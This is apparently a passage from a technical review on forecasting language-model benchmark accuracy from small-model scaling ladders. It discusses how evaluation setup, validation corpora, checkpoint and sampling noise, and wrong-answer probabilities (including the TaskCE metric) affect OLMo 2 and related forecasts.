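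CommonsenseQA is harder to explain because the studies differ in so many ways. Gadre and colleagues evaluated their models with LLM Foundry, whose version of CommonsenseQA has fewer answer options than the version in OLMES, the standard DataDecide follows. LLM Foundry varies the number of worked examples in the prompt from task to task, while OLMES uses five selected examples for each. The prompts are worded differently, and some tasks use the multiple-choice format in one package and ranked classification in the other. The models also have different architectures, and DataDecide took its C4 and RefinedWeb text from the versions in Dolma 1.7, another corpus.

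Having fewer answer options raises the chance level, but this alone is unlikely to make accuracy fall as the loss improves. In ranked classification, removing a wrong option never turns a correct choice into an incorrect one, so every model's score stays the same or goes up. The answer format is a more plausible explanation, because small models do so badly with multiple choice.

The OLMo 2 forecasts offer some indirect evidence that the evaluation matters here. They also use OLMES, and they predicted CommonsenseQA accuracy to within 3.1 and 3.5 points with task loss. Stage one missed the task loss by 12% and 19%, and the accuracy errors stayed small only because the CommonsenseQA curve has a shallow slope. Still, the results for both sets of models evaluated with OLMES give no reason to call the benchmark erratic.

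The comparison by Lourie and colleagues shows that the trend can change but doesn't identify the cause. A direct test of the cause would be to run the same checkpoints through both packages, changing one feature at a time.

Social IQa is also among the ten, but the comparison is unusable because LLM Foundry had wrong answer labels for it until version 0.5.0. The faulty scores could easily be mistaken for a failure of the models or the forecasting method. With correct labels and task loss, Bhagia and colleagues forecast Social IQa to within 1.2 and 1.6 points.

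### How the validation corpus can reverse a comparison

Gadre and colleagues measured each model's loss on several corpora, which let Lourie and colleagues plot the same accuracy scores against different losses. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using either loss on C4 or loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages as the horizontal axis.

On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and RedPajama follow the same curve when loss is measured on C4. When loss is measured on code, they follow separate curves, and the C4-trained models appear much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, RedPajama looks like the better training corpus when loss is measured on C4, but C4 looks better when loss is measured on code.

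An invented pair of models shows how this can happen. Suppose both score 30% on CoQA:

| Training corpus | CoQA accuracy | Loss on C4 | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| RedPajama | 30% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

When loss is measured on C4, the model trained on RedPajama reaches 30% accuracy at a higher loss than the model trained on C4, so RedPajama seems to give more accuracy for the same loss. When loss is measured on code, the C4 model has the higher loss at 30%, so C4 seems better, even though the two models are equally accurate. A model tends to have a low loss on text that resembles its training data, so the choice of validation corpus affects some models' losses more than others.

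A forecast is still possible when the ladder models and the target all train on the same data, because the forecaster needs only one curve and can use any validation corpus that gives a smooth one. Problems arise when a forecaster puts models with different training data on one curve, or uses the curves to decide which data is better. Lourie and colleagues note that comparing models trained on different data requires choosing a validation corpus.

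Meta's stage two combined models with different training data, using Llama 2 alongside the newer small runs. It was less exposed to this problem because it used task loss, which is computed from the benchmark's own answers. A change in training data can still alter the relation between the probability of the right answer and accuracy, for instance by making the wrong answers more or less probable.

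### What fixed training data guarantees

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which parts of a training setup change the relation between validation loss and task loss. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own models of around 420 million parameters and others from published ones. For each configuration, they fitted a shifted power law:

L_task = K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_task

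L_val is the validation loss and L_task is the task loss. E_val and E_task are the lowest values these losses can reach with that training data. K and κ set the scale and bend of the curve. The team then varied one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the original curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one corpus, the Pile, shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually made little difference, and changing the model size, the length of text processed at once or the optimiser settings made almost none. Some published models deviated from the curve for their data, possibly because they share parameters between their input and output layers.

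The architecture comparison included Llama, a transformer (the standard design for language models), and Mamba, which instead carries information forward in a compact internal state. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational content. The validation loss is an average over five corpora.

| Training corpus | Model | Validation loss | MMLU task loss | ARC-Easy task loss | HellaSwag task loss |
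|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same average validation loss, but the C4-trained one has more than twice the other's task loss on MMLU and does slightly better on HellaSwag. A forecaster who mixed these corpora might make only a small error on HellaSwag but a large one on MMLU.

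The architectures are not always interchangeable either. Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46 in task loss on ARC-Easy, almost as much as the 0.52 between the two Llama models trained on different data. The general finding holds better for the average over benchmarks than for ARC-Easy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss, not accuracy, so their result doesn't cover stage two. Their Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never exceeded chance on ARC-Challenge, yet task loss followed the power law as closely there as it did on other benchmarks.

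Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, and they use this to compare model designs by loss alone. They call the link between loss and ability the perplexity–capability correspondence, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lourie and Cho also wrote the paper that found that only 39% of tasks scaled regularly.

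The two positions are compatible. Two models with the same loss can have the same accuracy even on a benchmark where accuracy rises and then falls as loss decreases. The models then lie on one curve, but the curve need not be straight, and its path beyond the largest model is still unknown. The OLMo 2 ladder used the same data mixture and architecture as its targets, but its ARC-Challenge forecasts still missed by more than ten points.

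*Small-Scale Experiments* includes a limited check of whether the relationship between loss and accuracy holds when the architecture changes. The team trained transformers with two placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and plotted accuracy against loss on several benchmarks where small models already show some signal, including ARC-Easy. The results for both placements followed the same trend. However, the models had at most 134 million parameters, and benchmarks on which they scored at chance couldn't have contributed much to the test.

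The paper restricts its method to research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed, because its authors expect a change of data to break the correspondence. But developers often want to compare data. Meta's team compared data mixtures with small runs, then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture to measure benchmark scores directly.

That extra check is worthwhile because the benefit of a data change can depend on model size. Meta added the GSM8K training set to the final phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls towards zero. This improved Llama 3 8B's score on held-out GSM8K problems by 24.0%, but the 405B model's score improved negligibly.

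## Measurement noise and forecast error on 30 benchmarks

A model's benchmark score varies from one checkpoint to the next, even at the end of training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points. Some forecasts may therefore miss only because the score they are compared with is noisy. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 30 benchmarks, noisier ones tend to have larger forecast errors, but its figures also show that noise is far too small to account for the largest misses.

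### Thirty forecasts for OLMo 2 13B

Heineman and colleagues forecast the same 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as Bhagia and colleagues, using the same two formulas. The paper lists 25 ladder models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, while the earlier ladder had 16 models with up to 1.3 billion. To measure checkpoint noise, Heineman and colleagues scored the 13-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints, which are 1,000 training steps apart, and divided the standard deviation of the scores by their mean.

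The table combines the forecast errors from the paper's appendix with the noise it reports for the 13B model. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs, and the versions with a plus sign check the programs more strictly. GSM+ and the three GSM Symbolic sets contain reworked GSM8K problems. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, DROP and SQuAD test reading, and AutoBencher is a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. The third column shows the forecast error after the team averaged the last five checkpoints of each ladder model.

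| Benchmark | Absolute error (points) | With averaged ladder (points) | Relative error | Checkpoint noise (% of score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Social IQa | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| Jeopardy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1% | 0.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.9% | 4.5 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.1 | 1.0 | 15.3% | 7.6 |
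| MMLU | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3% | 0.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.5% | 1.0 |
| AGI Eval | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.4% | 1.8 |
| TriviaQA | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9% | 0.2 |
| MBPP | 2.6 | 1.8 | 11.6% | 5.7 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2% | 0.4 |
| AutoBencher | 3.9 | 3.7 | 7.5% | 1.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.0 | 3.4 | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.9% | 1.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 3.9 | 20.6% | 3.7 |
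| GSM Symbolic P2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 164.5% | 16.5 |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 8.9 | 24.0% | 6.1 |
| MedMCQA | 7.7 | 8.0 | 19.7% | 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.4 | 8.4 | 13.0% | 1.4 |
| MBPP+ | 9.1 | 8.8 | 33.1% | 5.6 |
| Winogrande | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.5% | 0.9 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 17.4 | 1.8 | 306.2% | 14.6 |
| GSM Symbolic P1 | 27.2 | 83.6 | 178.5% | 6.9 |
| GSM+ | 29.1 | 28.5 | 130.0% | 3.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33.1 | 33.1 | 66.6% | not listed |
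| DROP | 35.2 | 35.2 | 68.8% | 1.9 |
| GSM Symbolic | 39.9 | 38.9 | 132.6% | 4.3 |

Ten forecasts were within 2 points of the measured score, and seven were off by 10 points or more. Heineman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.653 between checkpoint noise and relative error across the benchmarks. The corresponding R² is 0.426, so differences in noise statistically account for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, a blog post on the same work, Ai2 (the institute that trained OLMo 2) gives an R² of 0.471 with noise measured over 50 checkpoints.

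The correlation probably overstates the role of noise, because forecast error and checkpoint noise are both divided by the target model's score, and a low score inflates both. The model scored only about 7% on Minerva MATH, so a miss of 1.1 points was a relative error of 15%, and half a point of checkpoint noise became 7.6%. On TriviaQA, the miss was twice as large in points but only 2.9% in relative terms, because the model scored about 81%.

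Calculated from the rounded figures for the 29 benchmarks with a listed noise value, the correlation between noise and forecast error is about 0.77 when both are relative and about 0.34 when both are in points. The first figure differs from the published 0.653, probably because the paper's plot and appendix don't use exactly the same errors. Noise is a much weaker guide to how many points a forecast will miss by than the published correlation suggests.

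Noise on the same benchmark varies between models. On GSM8K it fell from 15.3% of the score for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 2.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one, largely because the score rose. This noise is the scatter between checkpoints of one run, whereas Lourie and colleagues define their "noisy" class by the scatter between models.

### What a noisy target can hide

Suppose a model's accuracy fluctuates around 60%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between checkpoints. If the developer scores only one checkpoint, a forecast of exactly 60% will miss that score by 0.8 points on average, and by more than 2 points about one time in twenty. A forecast of 61% may match the score exactly, so one score can't show which forecast was better.

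Heineman and colleagues therefore treat the target's noise as a floor for the forecast error, which can fall below it only by chance. TriviaQA's relative error of 2.9% is about 12 times its checkpoint noise, so the fitted curves were wrong by roughly that much. HumanEval+ had a larger error, 3.9%, but its noise was 4.5%, so that forecast could have been almost exactly right or wrong by several per cent.

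The paper illustrates this with MBPP+, Social IQa, MMLU and TriviaQA, which it describes as having similar errors of around 2 to 3% but different amounts of noise. In its appendix, MMLU and TriviaQA are close to that range, but Social IQa has an error of 0.8% and MBPP+ has one of 33%. Other examples still support the argument, but these errors depend on details of the fit. For MBPP, the appendix gives an error of 11.6%, another comparison in the paper gives 23.6%, and the blog post gives 15.7%.

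Averaging the target's last checkpoints makes the check more precise, and the team did this for the forecast errors reported in the appendix. If the checkpoints varied independently, an average of five would have less than half the noise of one. But all the checkpoints of a run share the same starting parameters and order of training data, so averaging can't remove the effect of either.

The team trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 for the starting parameters and 0.86 for the data order. Measuring checkpoint noise is therefore a way to identify unsteady benchmarks that takes little compute. These correlations don't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and anyone is unlikely to test this at 13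 billion parameters because it would mean training a model of that size ten times.

### Averaging checkpoints, dropping subtasks and changing the metric

Noise in the ladder models can add more forecast error than noise in the target, because a small error in the fitted curve grows with extrapolation. If this were the main cause of forecast error, averaging the ladder models' checkpoints should reduce the error substantially. Heineman and colleagues report improvements on 20 of the 30 benchmarks, but several are only a hundredth of a point.

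Averaging the ladder greatly reduced the forecast error on a few benchmarks, from 4.1 to 2.5 points on BoolQ, from 7.5 to 3.9 on GSM8K and from 17.4 to 1.8 on Minerva MATH 500. The error barely changed on ARC-Challenge, from 8.44 to 8.43, and didn't change on ARC-Easy. On GSM Symbolic P1, the forecast from the averaged ladder was about 99% for a model that scored about 15%. Averaging over benchmarks also gave mixed results. The error on the mean of all 30 was 1.0 point, worse than on HellaSwag or Jeopardy alone. The error on the mean of the mathematics benchmarks was 11.3 points before the ladder was averaged and 2.3 after.

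The second remedy was to drop noisy subtasks. The team calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, defining the signal as the largest score gap between any two comparable models, divided by their mean score. Together, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios had a better ratio than the full benchmark. Low ratios may partly reflect bad questions. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

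Ai2 reports that this selection of 16 subjects reduced the forecasting error for MMLU by 32%. But the paper describes the plotted quantity as noise around the target's score, which is different from forecast error, so it's unclear whether the forecasts improved that much. Even if they did, a developer couldn't tell from a forecast for 16 subjects what the model will score on all 57.

The third change replaced the score with the task loss on the same questions. A small shift in the probability of the right answer can change a response from wrong to right, which changes accuracy by a whole question but barely changes the loss. On Minerva MATH, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6. When ladder models with up to 1 billion parameters were used to forecast the 13B model, the relative error fell on 73% of the benchmarks but rose sharply on some others.

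| Benchmark | Relative error in the score | Relative error in the task loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Jeopardy | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD | 7.6% | 27.8% |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the last column measures only the error of stage one and omits any error from converting loss into accuracy. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, since the effect of a loss error on accuracy depends on the slope of the sigmoid. Task loss is a good choice for a developer who only needs to compare two training recipes, but a forecast of it doesn't give the large model's accuracy.

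### The earlier evidence from OLMo 2

Bhagia and colleagues had already linked noise to forecast error in their work on the 7B and 13B models. They calculated the standard deviation of task loss over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model's longest training run. Unlike the target model's noise, a developer can measure this before training the target.

Across ten benchmarks, Bhagia and colleagues found that noise in the loss correlated with the stage-two error at 0.82 for the 7B model and 0.855 for the 13B. The ten include BoolQ and Winogrande, which they had left out of their main forecasts because they considered them too noisy.

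| Benchmark | Noise in task loss | Stage-two error | End-to-end error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 0.0115 | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.0068 | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| MMLU | 0.0026 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
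| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Winogrande has by far the noisiest loss and the largest stage-two error, and it accounts for most of the correlation. The rounded values in the table reproduce the 0.82 for all ten benchmarks, but without Winogrande the correlation falls to about 0.33. With only nine benchmarks, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

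Developers also care more about end-to-end error than stage-two error, and the same calculation with end-to-end error gives about 0.32 across all ten benchmarks, including Winogrande. CommonsenseQA has the third-noisiest loss but the second-smallest stage-two error. ARC-Challenge has less noise than the average benchmark but the largest end-to-end error. HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU have both low noise and small errors, so low noise may be a reasonable sign that a benchmark is safe to forecast, but high noise is little help in predicting how large the error will be.

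### Sampling error from the size of the test

A short test adds another kind of uncertainty. If a model would answer a share p of all possible questions of some type correctly, its score on n randomly drawn questions has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

OpenBookQA has 500 questions, and the 7B model answered about 49% of them correctly. The formula gives a sampling error of √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or about 2.2 points. The forecast missed by 5.2 points, or 26 questions. The table below shows the sampling error for the eight benchmarks in the main OLMo 2 forecasts, calculated from the test sizes that Bhagia and colleagues list. The checkpoint noise is for their ladder model's accuracy, and the last column is the end-to-end miss for the 7B model divided by the sampling error.

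| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling error (points) | Checkpoint noise (points) | 7B miss as a multiple of sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 11 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 |
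| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Checkpoint noise is smaller than sampling error on all eight, as one would expect, since neighbouring checkpoints get mostly the same questions right.

The sampling error is only a rough guide to how accurate a forecast will be. The ladder models and the target all answer the same questions, so an unusually easy selection raises all their scores and much of its effect cancels out. But a short test can still happen to have too many or too few questions that become solvable between the ladder models' sizes and the target's. Bhagia and colleagues give the most weight to MMLU and HellaSwag for this reason, and regard the results on OpenBookQA as inconsistent.

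A longer benchmark doesn't necessarily have less checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of several benchmarks and found that some improved little beyond about 1,000 questions. Three hundred questions from ARC-Easy gave a steadier score than all of AutoBencher's roughly 30,000, which suggests that automatically generating more questions is a poor way to make a benchmark easier to forecast.

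### Which misses noise could explain

Noise could account for most of the smallest errors. In the 30-benchmark study, the forecasts for Social IQa, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and Jeopardy were all within about 1.5 times the target's checkpoint noise, so ranking these four by predictability would be meaningless. Noise could also explain much of the error on OpenBookQA. The earlier forecasts missed by 5.2 and 3.8 points, while sampling error and roughly 1 point of checkpoint noise together have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For BoolQ and GSM8K, averaging the ladder improved the forecasts, which is decent evidence that noise caused part of the miss.

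On benchmarks with little noise, even a small error can reveal a fault in the fitted curves. The MMLU forecast missed by 1.7 points, more than five times the checkpoint noise, so the error probably reflects a real fault, even if few developers would mind an error of that size. The forecasts for GSM+ and DROP probably reflect real faults too, since they missed by 29 and 35 points where the noise was about 1.

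On ARC-Challenge, sampling error and the 13B model's checkpoint noise together come to about 1.7 points, while the forecasts missed by 10.4 and 11.1 points, more than six times as much. Both forecasts were too low, but this proves little by itself because they came from the same ladder, and one unlucky ladder run could have lowered both. The earlier study contains a hint of this. When Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curves to fewer models, the errors grew on most benchmarks but shrank slightly on the two ARC sets. Neither group refitted its forecast to a retrained ladder, so noise from the ladder runs may well have contributed to the error in stage one.

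Measurement noise is a less convincing explanation for the error in stage two, which converts loss into accuracy. In the 30-benchmark study, stage one missed the ARC-Challenge task loss by only about 0.02 bits per byte. On the sigmoid that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, a loss error of that size changes accuracy by at most 2.5 points, yet the accuracy forecast was off by 8.4 points. If the 30-benchmark study's curve is about as steep, about 6 points of the error came from stage two, and averaging the ladder's checkpoints did nothing to reduce them.

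## Wrong answers in multiple-choice scoring

One likely reason for the stage-two error on ARC-Challenge is that task loss is computed only from the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer scores higher than every wrong one.

### How a better model can get a question wrong

Suppose two models assign the probabilities below to the four options in the question about the Earth's core, where the correct answer is iron. The probabilities don't add up to 100% because a model could also continue the prompt with any other text. The Brier score is explained further down.

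| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "iron" | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of "magma" | 4% | 25% |
| Probability of "basalt" | 2% | 3% |
| Probability of "quartz" | 1% | 2% |
| Task loss (bits per byte) | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Iron's share of the four | 59% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The probability of iron doubles and the task loss falls by 30%, but the answer changes from right to wrong because the probability of magma rises by more. Correcting for answer length doesn't change this. This could happen if a model first learns to answer questions about the Earth's interior with geological words and only later learns which word fits. A third, even larger model might give iron 60% and magma 15%, and answer correctly again.

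If the model's answers to 50 out of 1,000 questions change from right to wrong while 50 others change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, even if the correct answer has become more probable on every question.

The model must be right if it gives iron, the correct answer, more than 50% of the probability across the four options, and wrong if it gives iron less than 25%, since some other option then has more. In between, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a correct answer with 40%. The model is right if the other three options have 20% each, and wrong if one of them has all 60%.

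### Where the correlation with compute is lost

In a paper released in June 2024 and published at ICML in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers are a major reason why accuracy is harder to predict than loss. To test this, they evaluated five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and OpenBookQA. The families were Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, INCITE, LLM360's Amber and the first generation of OLMo, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. They analysed both series of models of increasing size and series of successive checkpoints of one model.

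Evaluators calculate accuracy from the log-likelihood of the correct answer in several steps, and the team followed the score of each question through all of them:

- The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer among all possible texts.
- Taking the exponential turns it into an ordinary probability, such as iron's 20%.
- Dividing that by the summed probabilities of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share, such as iron's 40%.
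- Accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

The Brier score can replace accuracy as the last step. It adds up the squared differences between each option's share of the probability and its ideal value, 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Unlike accuracy, it changes gradually as those shares change.

For every question, the team calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models of one series. They used three correlation measures. One of them, the Spearman correlation, compares only rankings. It is 1 if the score rises with every increase in compute, and close to 0 if the score has no tendency to rise or fall. They then counted how many questions had a correlation above a given threshold. For ARC-Challenge and a threshold of 0.75, the results were:

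| Score | Depends on wrong answers | Questions with a Spearman correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | No | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | No | The same, since the ranking doesn't change |
| Correct answer's share of the options | Yes | About 40% |
| Brier score | Yes | Little or no further change |
| Accuracy | Yes | Lower again |

The fall from 90% to 40% happens at the step where the wrong answers enter the calculation. That step comes before the score is reduced to right or wrong, so replacing accuracy with a smoother measure such as the Brier score doesn't restore the correlation.

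The paper's main text gives these percentages only for ARC-Challenge. It plots the other benchmarks and describes their pattern as similar, but doesn't identify which lost most. To check the pattern more widely, the team summarised each set of correlations with four statistics, such as the mean and the median. The scores were in the expected order in at least 82%, 86% or 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic, depending on which of three correlation measures was used.

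Part of the last drop, from share to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on a single question has only two values, which limits how well it can correlate with anything. For example, if the smallest of eight models gets a question wrong and the other seven get it right, accuracy never falls as model size increases, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.58. If the four smallest models get it wrong and the four largest get it right, the correlation is 0.87. The earlier drop is much stronger evidence that wrong answers matter, because the probability and the share are both continuous and so don't have this problem.

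The result's implications for a whole benchmark are less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong answers don't average out over many questions, because a shift matters only when one of the wrong answers is strong enough to compete with the correct one. That is true, but a fitted curve can still account for the effect if the effect stays the same function of the loss. If wrong answers lower accuracy by about ten points for every model with a certain task loss, the sigmoid is ten points lower there. Bhagia and colleagues' MMLU curve doesn't use the wrong answers at all, yet given the true task loss, it predicted the 7B model's accuracy with a relative error of only 0.3%.

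Forecasts can go wrong when the balance changes between the ladder models and the target, for instance because larger models have learned a common misconception or learned to reject one. Correlations for single questions can't show how often this happens. The team had the scores of whole model families and made no forecasts for held-out models, a gap they acknowledge. Their explanation also doesn't directly apply to GSM8K or other benchmarks where the model writes its own answer, since those have no fixed list of wrong answers to compare.

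### Forecasting each wrong answer

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the wrong answers too, by fitting a separate scaling trend to every option of every question. The forecaster would then count the questions on which the target model is predicted to give the correct answer the highest probability. An average over the benchmark wouldn't be enough, because the average probability of wrong answers doesn't show whether any one of them is more probable than the correct answer on a particular question.

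There is some preliminary evidence that the probabilities of wrong answers could be forecast from compute. On several benchmarks, they rise with compute, as does the probability of the correct answer. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varies by many orders of magnitude. The paper doesn't establish whether such trends can be extrapolated accurately and leaves the question to future work.

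It is unclear whether anyone has since carried out the full proposal. The closest later studies forecast a summary of the wrong answers' probabilities rather than each probability separately. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which examines how pretraining interacts with retrieval (letting a model look up documents), fits scaling laws to the Brier score and the error rate on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most for small models with little pretraining, but raised it most relative to the competing answers for larger models with more pretraining. As in the ARC-Challenge correlations, including the wrong answers in the score changed the result, even before the model's choice was marked right or wrong.

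*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) still calculates its benchmark loss from the correct choice alone, and compares all the choices only when it calculates accuracy.

### TaskCE, a loss that includes the wrong answers

Bhagia and colleagues tested a simpler remedy in their OLMo 2 forecasts. They kept the two stages but replaced task loss with task cross-entropy, or TaskCE, which combines the losses of all the options:

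TaskCE = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ L(correct, i) + ln Σₖ e^(−L(k, i)) ]

Here n is the number of questions, L(k, i) is the loss of option k on question i, and L(correct, i) is the loss of the correct option. If L is the plain negative log-likelihood, the bracket is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's share. In the iron example, it rises from 0.53 for the small model to 0.92 for the larger one. This increase reflects the larger model's worse answer, whereas the task loss improves.

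For stage one, the team fitted the Chinchilla formula to TaskCE. For stage two, they needed a new curve, because accuracy in the ladder models was closer to a straight line when plotted against TaskCE than against task loss. They chose

Acc = 1 − a × ln σ(−k × (TaskCE − T₀))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and a, k and T₀ are fitted, with a negative. The curve is nearly straight at high values of TaskCE and flattens towards 100% accuracy at low ones. It isn't valid for models that are still guessing, so the team fitted it only to checkpoints from the second half of each training run.

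The next table gives the end-to-end errors in points. The change is relative to the same forecast with ordinary task loss, and the averages are calculated from the rows.

| Benchmark | 7B error with TaskCE | Change | 13B error with TaskCE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 4.5 | −3.5 | 5.4 | −4.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 3.5 | −1.7 | 0.1 | −3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | −1.2 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Social IQa | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
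| PIQA | 2.5 | +1.7 | 2.4 | +1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.1 | +2.7 | 12.3 | +1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 5.9 | +4.7 | 8.7 | +6.6 |
| MMLU | 9.0 | +8.4 | 10.4 | +10.1 |
| Average | 5.1 | +1.3 | 5.3 | +1.1 |

TaskCE lowered forecast error on the same four benchmarks for both models and raised it on the other four. On OpenBookQA, the 13B error fell from 3.7 or 3.8 points (the paper prints both) to 0.1. That is half a question out of 500, far below the benchmark's sampling error of about 2 points, so luck must have played a part. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gains on ARC-Easy, where sampling error is only 0.7 points. But the error rose from 0.3 to 10.4 points on MMLU and from 2.1 to 8.7 on HellaSwag. Bhagia and colleagues give these two benchmarks the most weight, so they prefer ordinary task loss overall.

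### Why the better predictor gave worse forecasts

Including the wrong answers did improve stage two. The average relative error in accuracy was 2.75% using the targets' true TaskCE, compared with 3.6% using their true task loss. The fit was particularly good on ARC-Challenge, which supports the idea that wrong answers caused some of the stage-two error on that benchmark. Most of the damage to the end-to-end forecasts came from stage one.

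Bhagia and colleagues explain this by the narrow range of TaskCE. PIQA has two options, so a model that gives both the same probability has a TaskCE of ln 2, or 0.69. At 0.65, accuracy is already 83%. Over that range, a change of 0.01 in TaskCE corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy on average, compared with at most 0.6 points for the same change in task loss on the curve the team fitted earlier. For the 13B model, the stage-one forecast of TaskCE on PIQA was off by 0.6%, but the accuracy forecast was off by 2.9% in relative terms. On ARC-Challenge, a stage-one error of 4.7% led to an accuracy error of 19.5%.

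The range is probably so narrow because of the correction for answer length. The paper notes that the losses in the formula may be divided by the number of characters, and the PIQA values make sense only if something like this was done. A TaskCE of 0.65 means that the correct answer's typical share is e^(−0.65), or 52%, which seems far too close to 50% for a model that is right 83% of the time. But if the shares come from losses per character, 52% corresponds to a gap of about 0.09 per character between the two answers' losses. Over 50 characters, the gap adds up to 4.4, which makes the correct answer about 80 times as probable as the wrong one. In the iron example, dividing by length shrinks the change in TaskCE from 0.39 to 0.02.

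A narrow range would matter little if stage one were accurate enough, but TaskCE also seems harder to extrapolate. With two options, TaskCE depends only on the difference between their losses. Suppose the correct answer has a loss of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.90. If the forecasts are off by 1% in opposite directions, at 0.808 and 0.891, the predicted difference is 0.083 instead of 0.10, an error of 17%. If both are off in the same direction, the errors mostly cancel.

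There is little reason to expect the Chinchilla formula to describe the difference between the two losses, even if it describes each loss well. Both losses can fall smoothly with scale while the difference widens, narrows or changes sign. Bhagia and colleagues found that the fitted curves were too pessimistic about the ladder models with the shortest training and too optimistic about those with the longest, at both the smallest and largest model sizes. They question whether the formula would hold at much larger scales.

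HellaSwag is a partial exception because its stage-two fit was also substantially worse. The ladder models' scores were all on the straight part of the curve, so there was little evidence of where it would begin to flatten. Fitting a different curve might have reduced that error without changing the loss.

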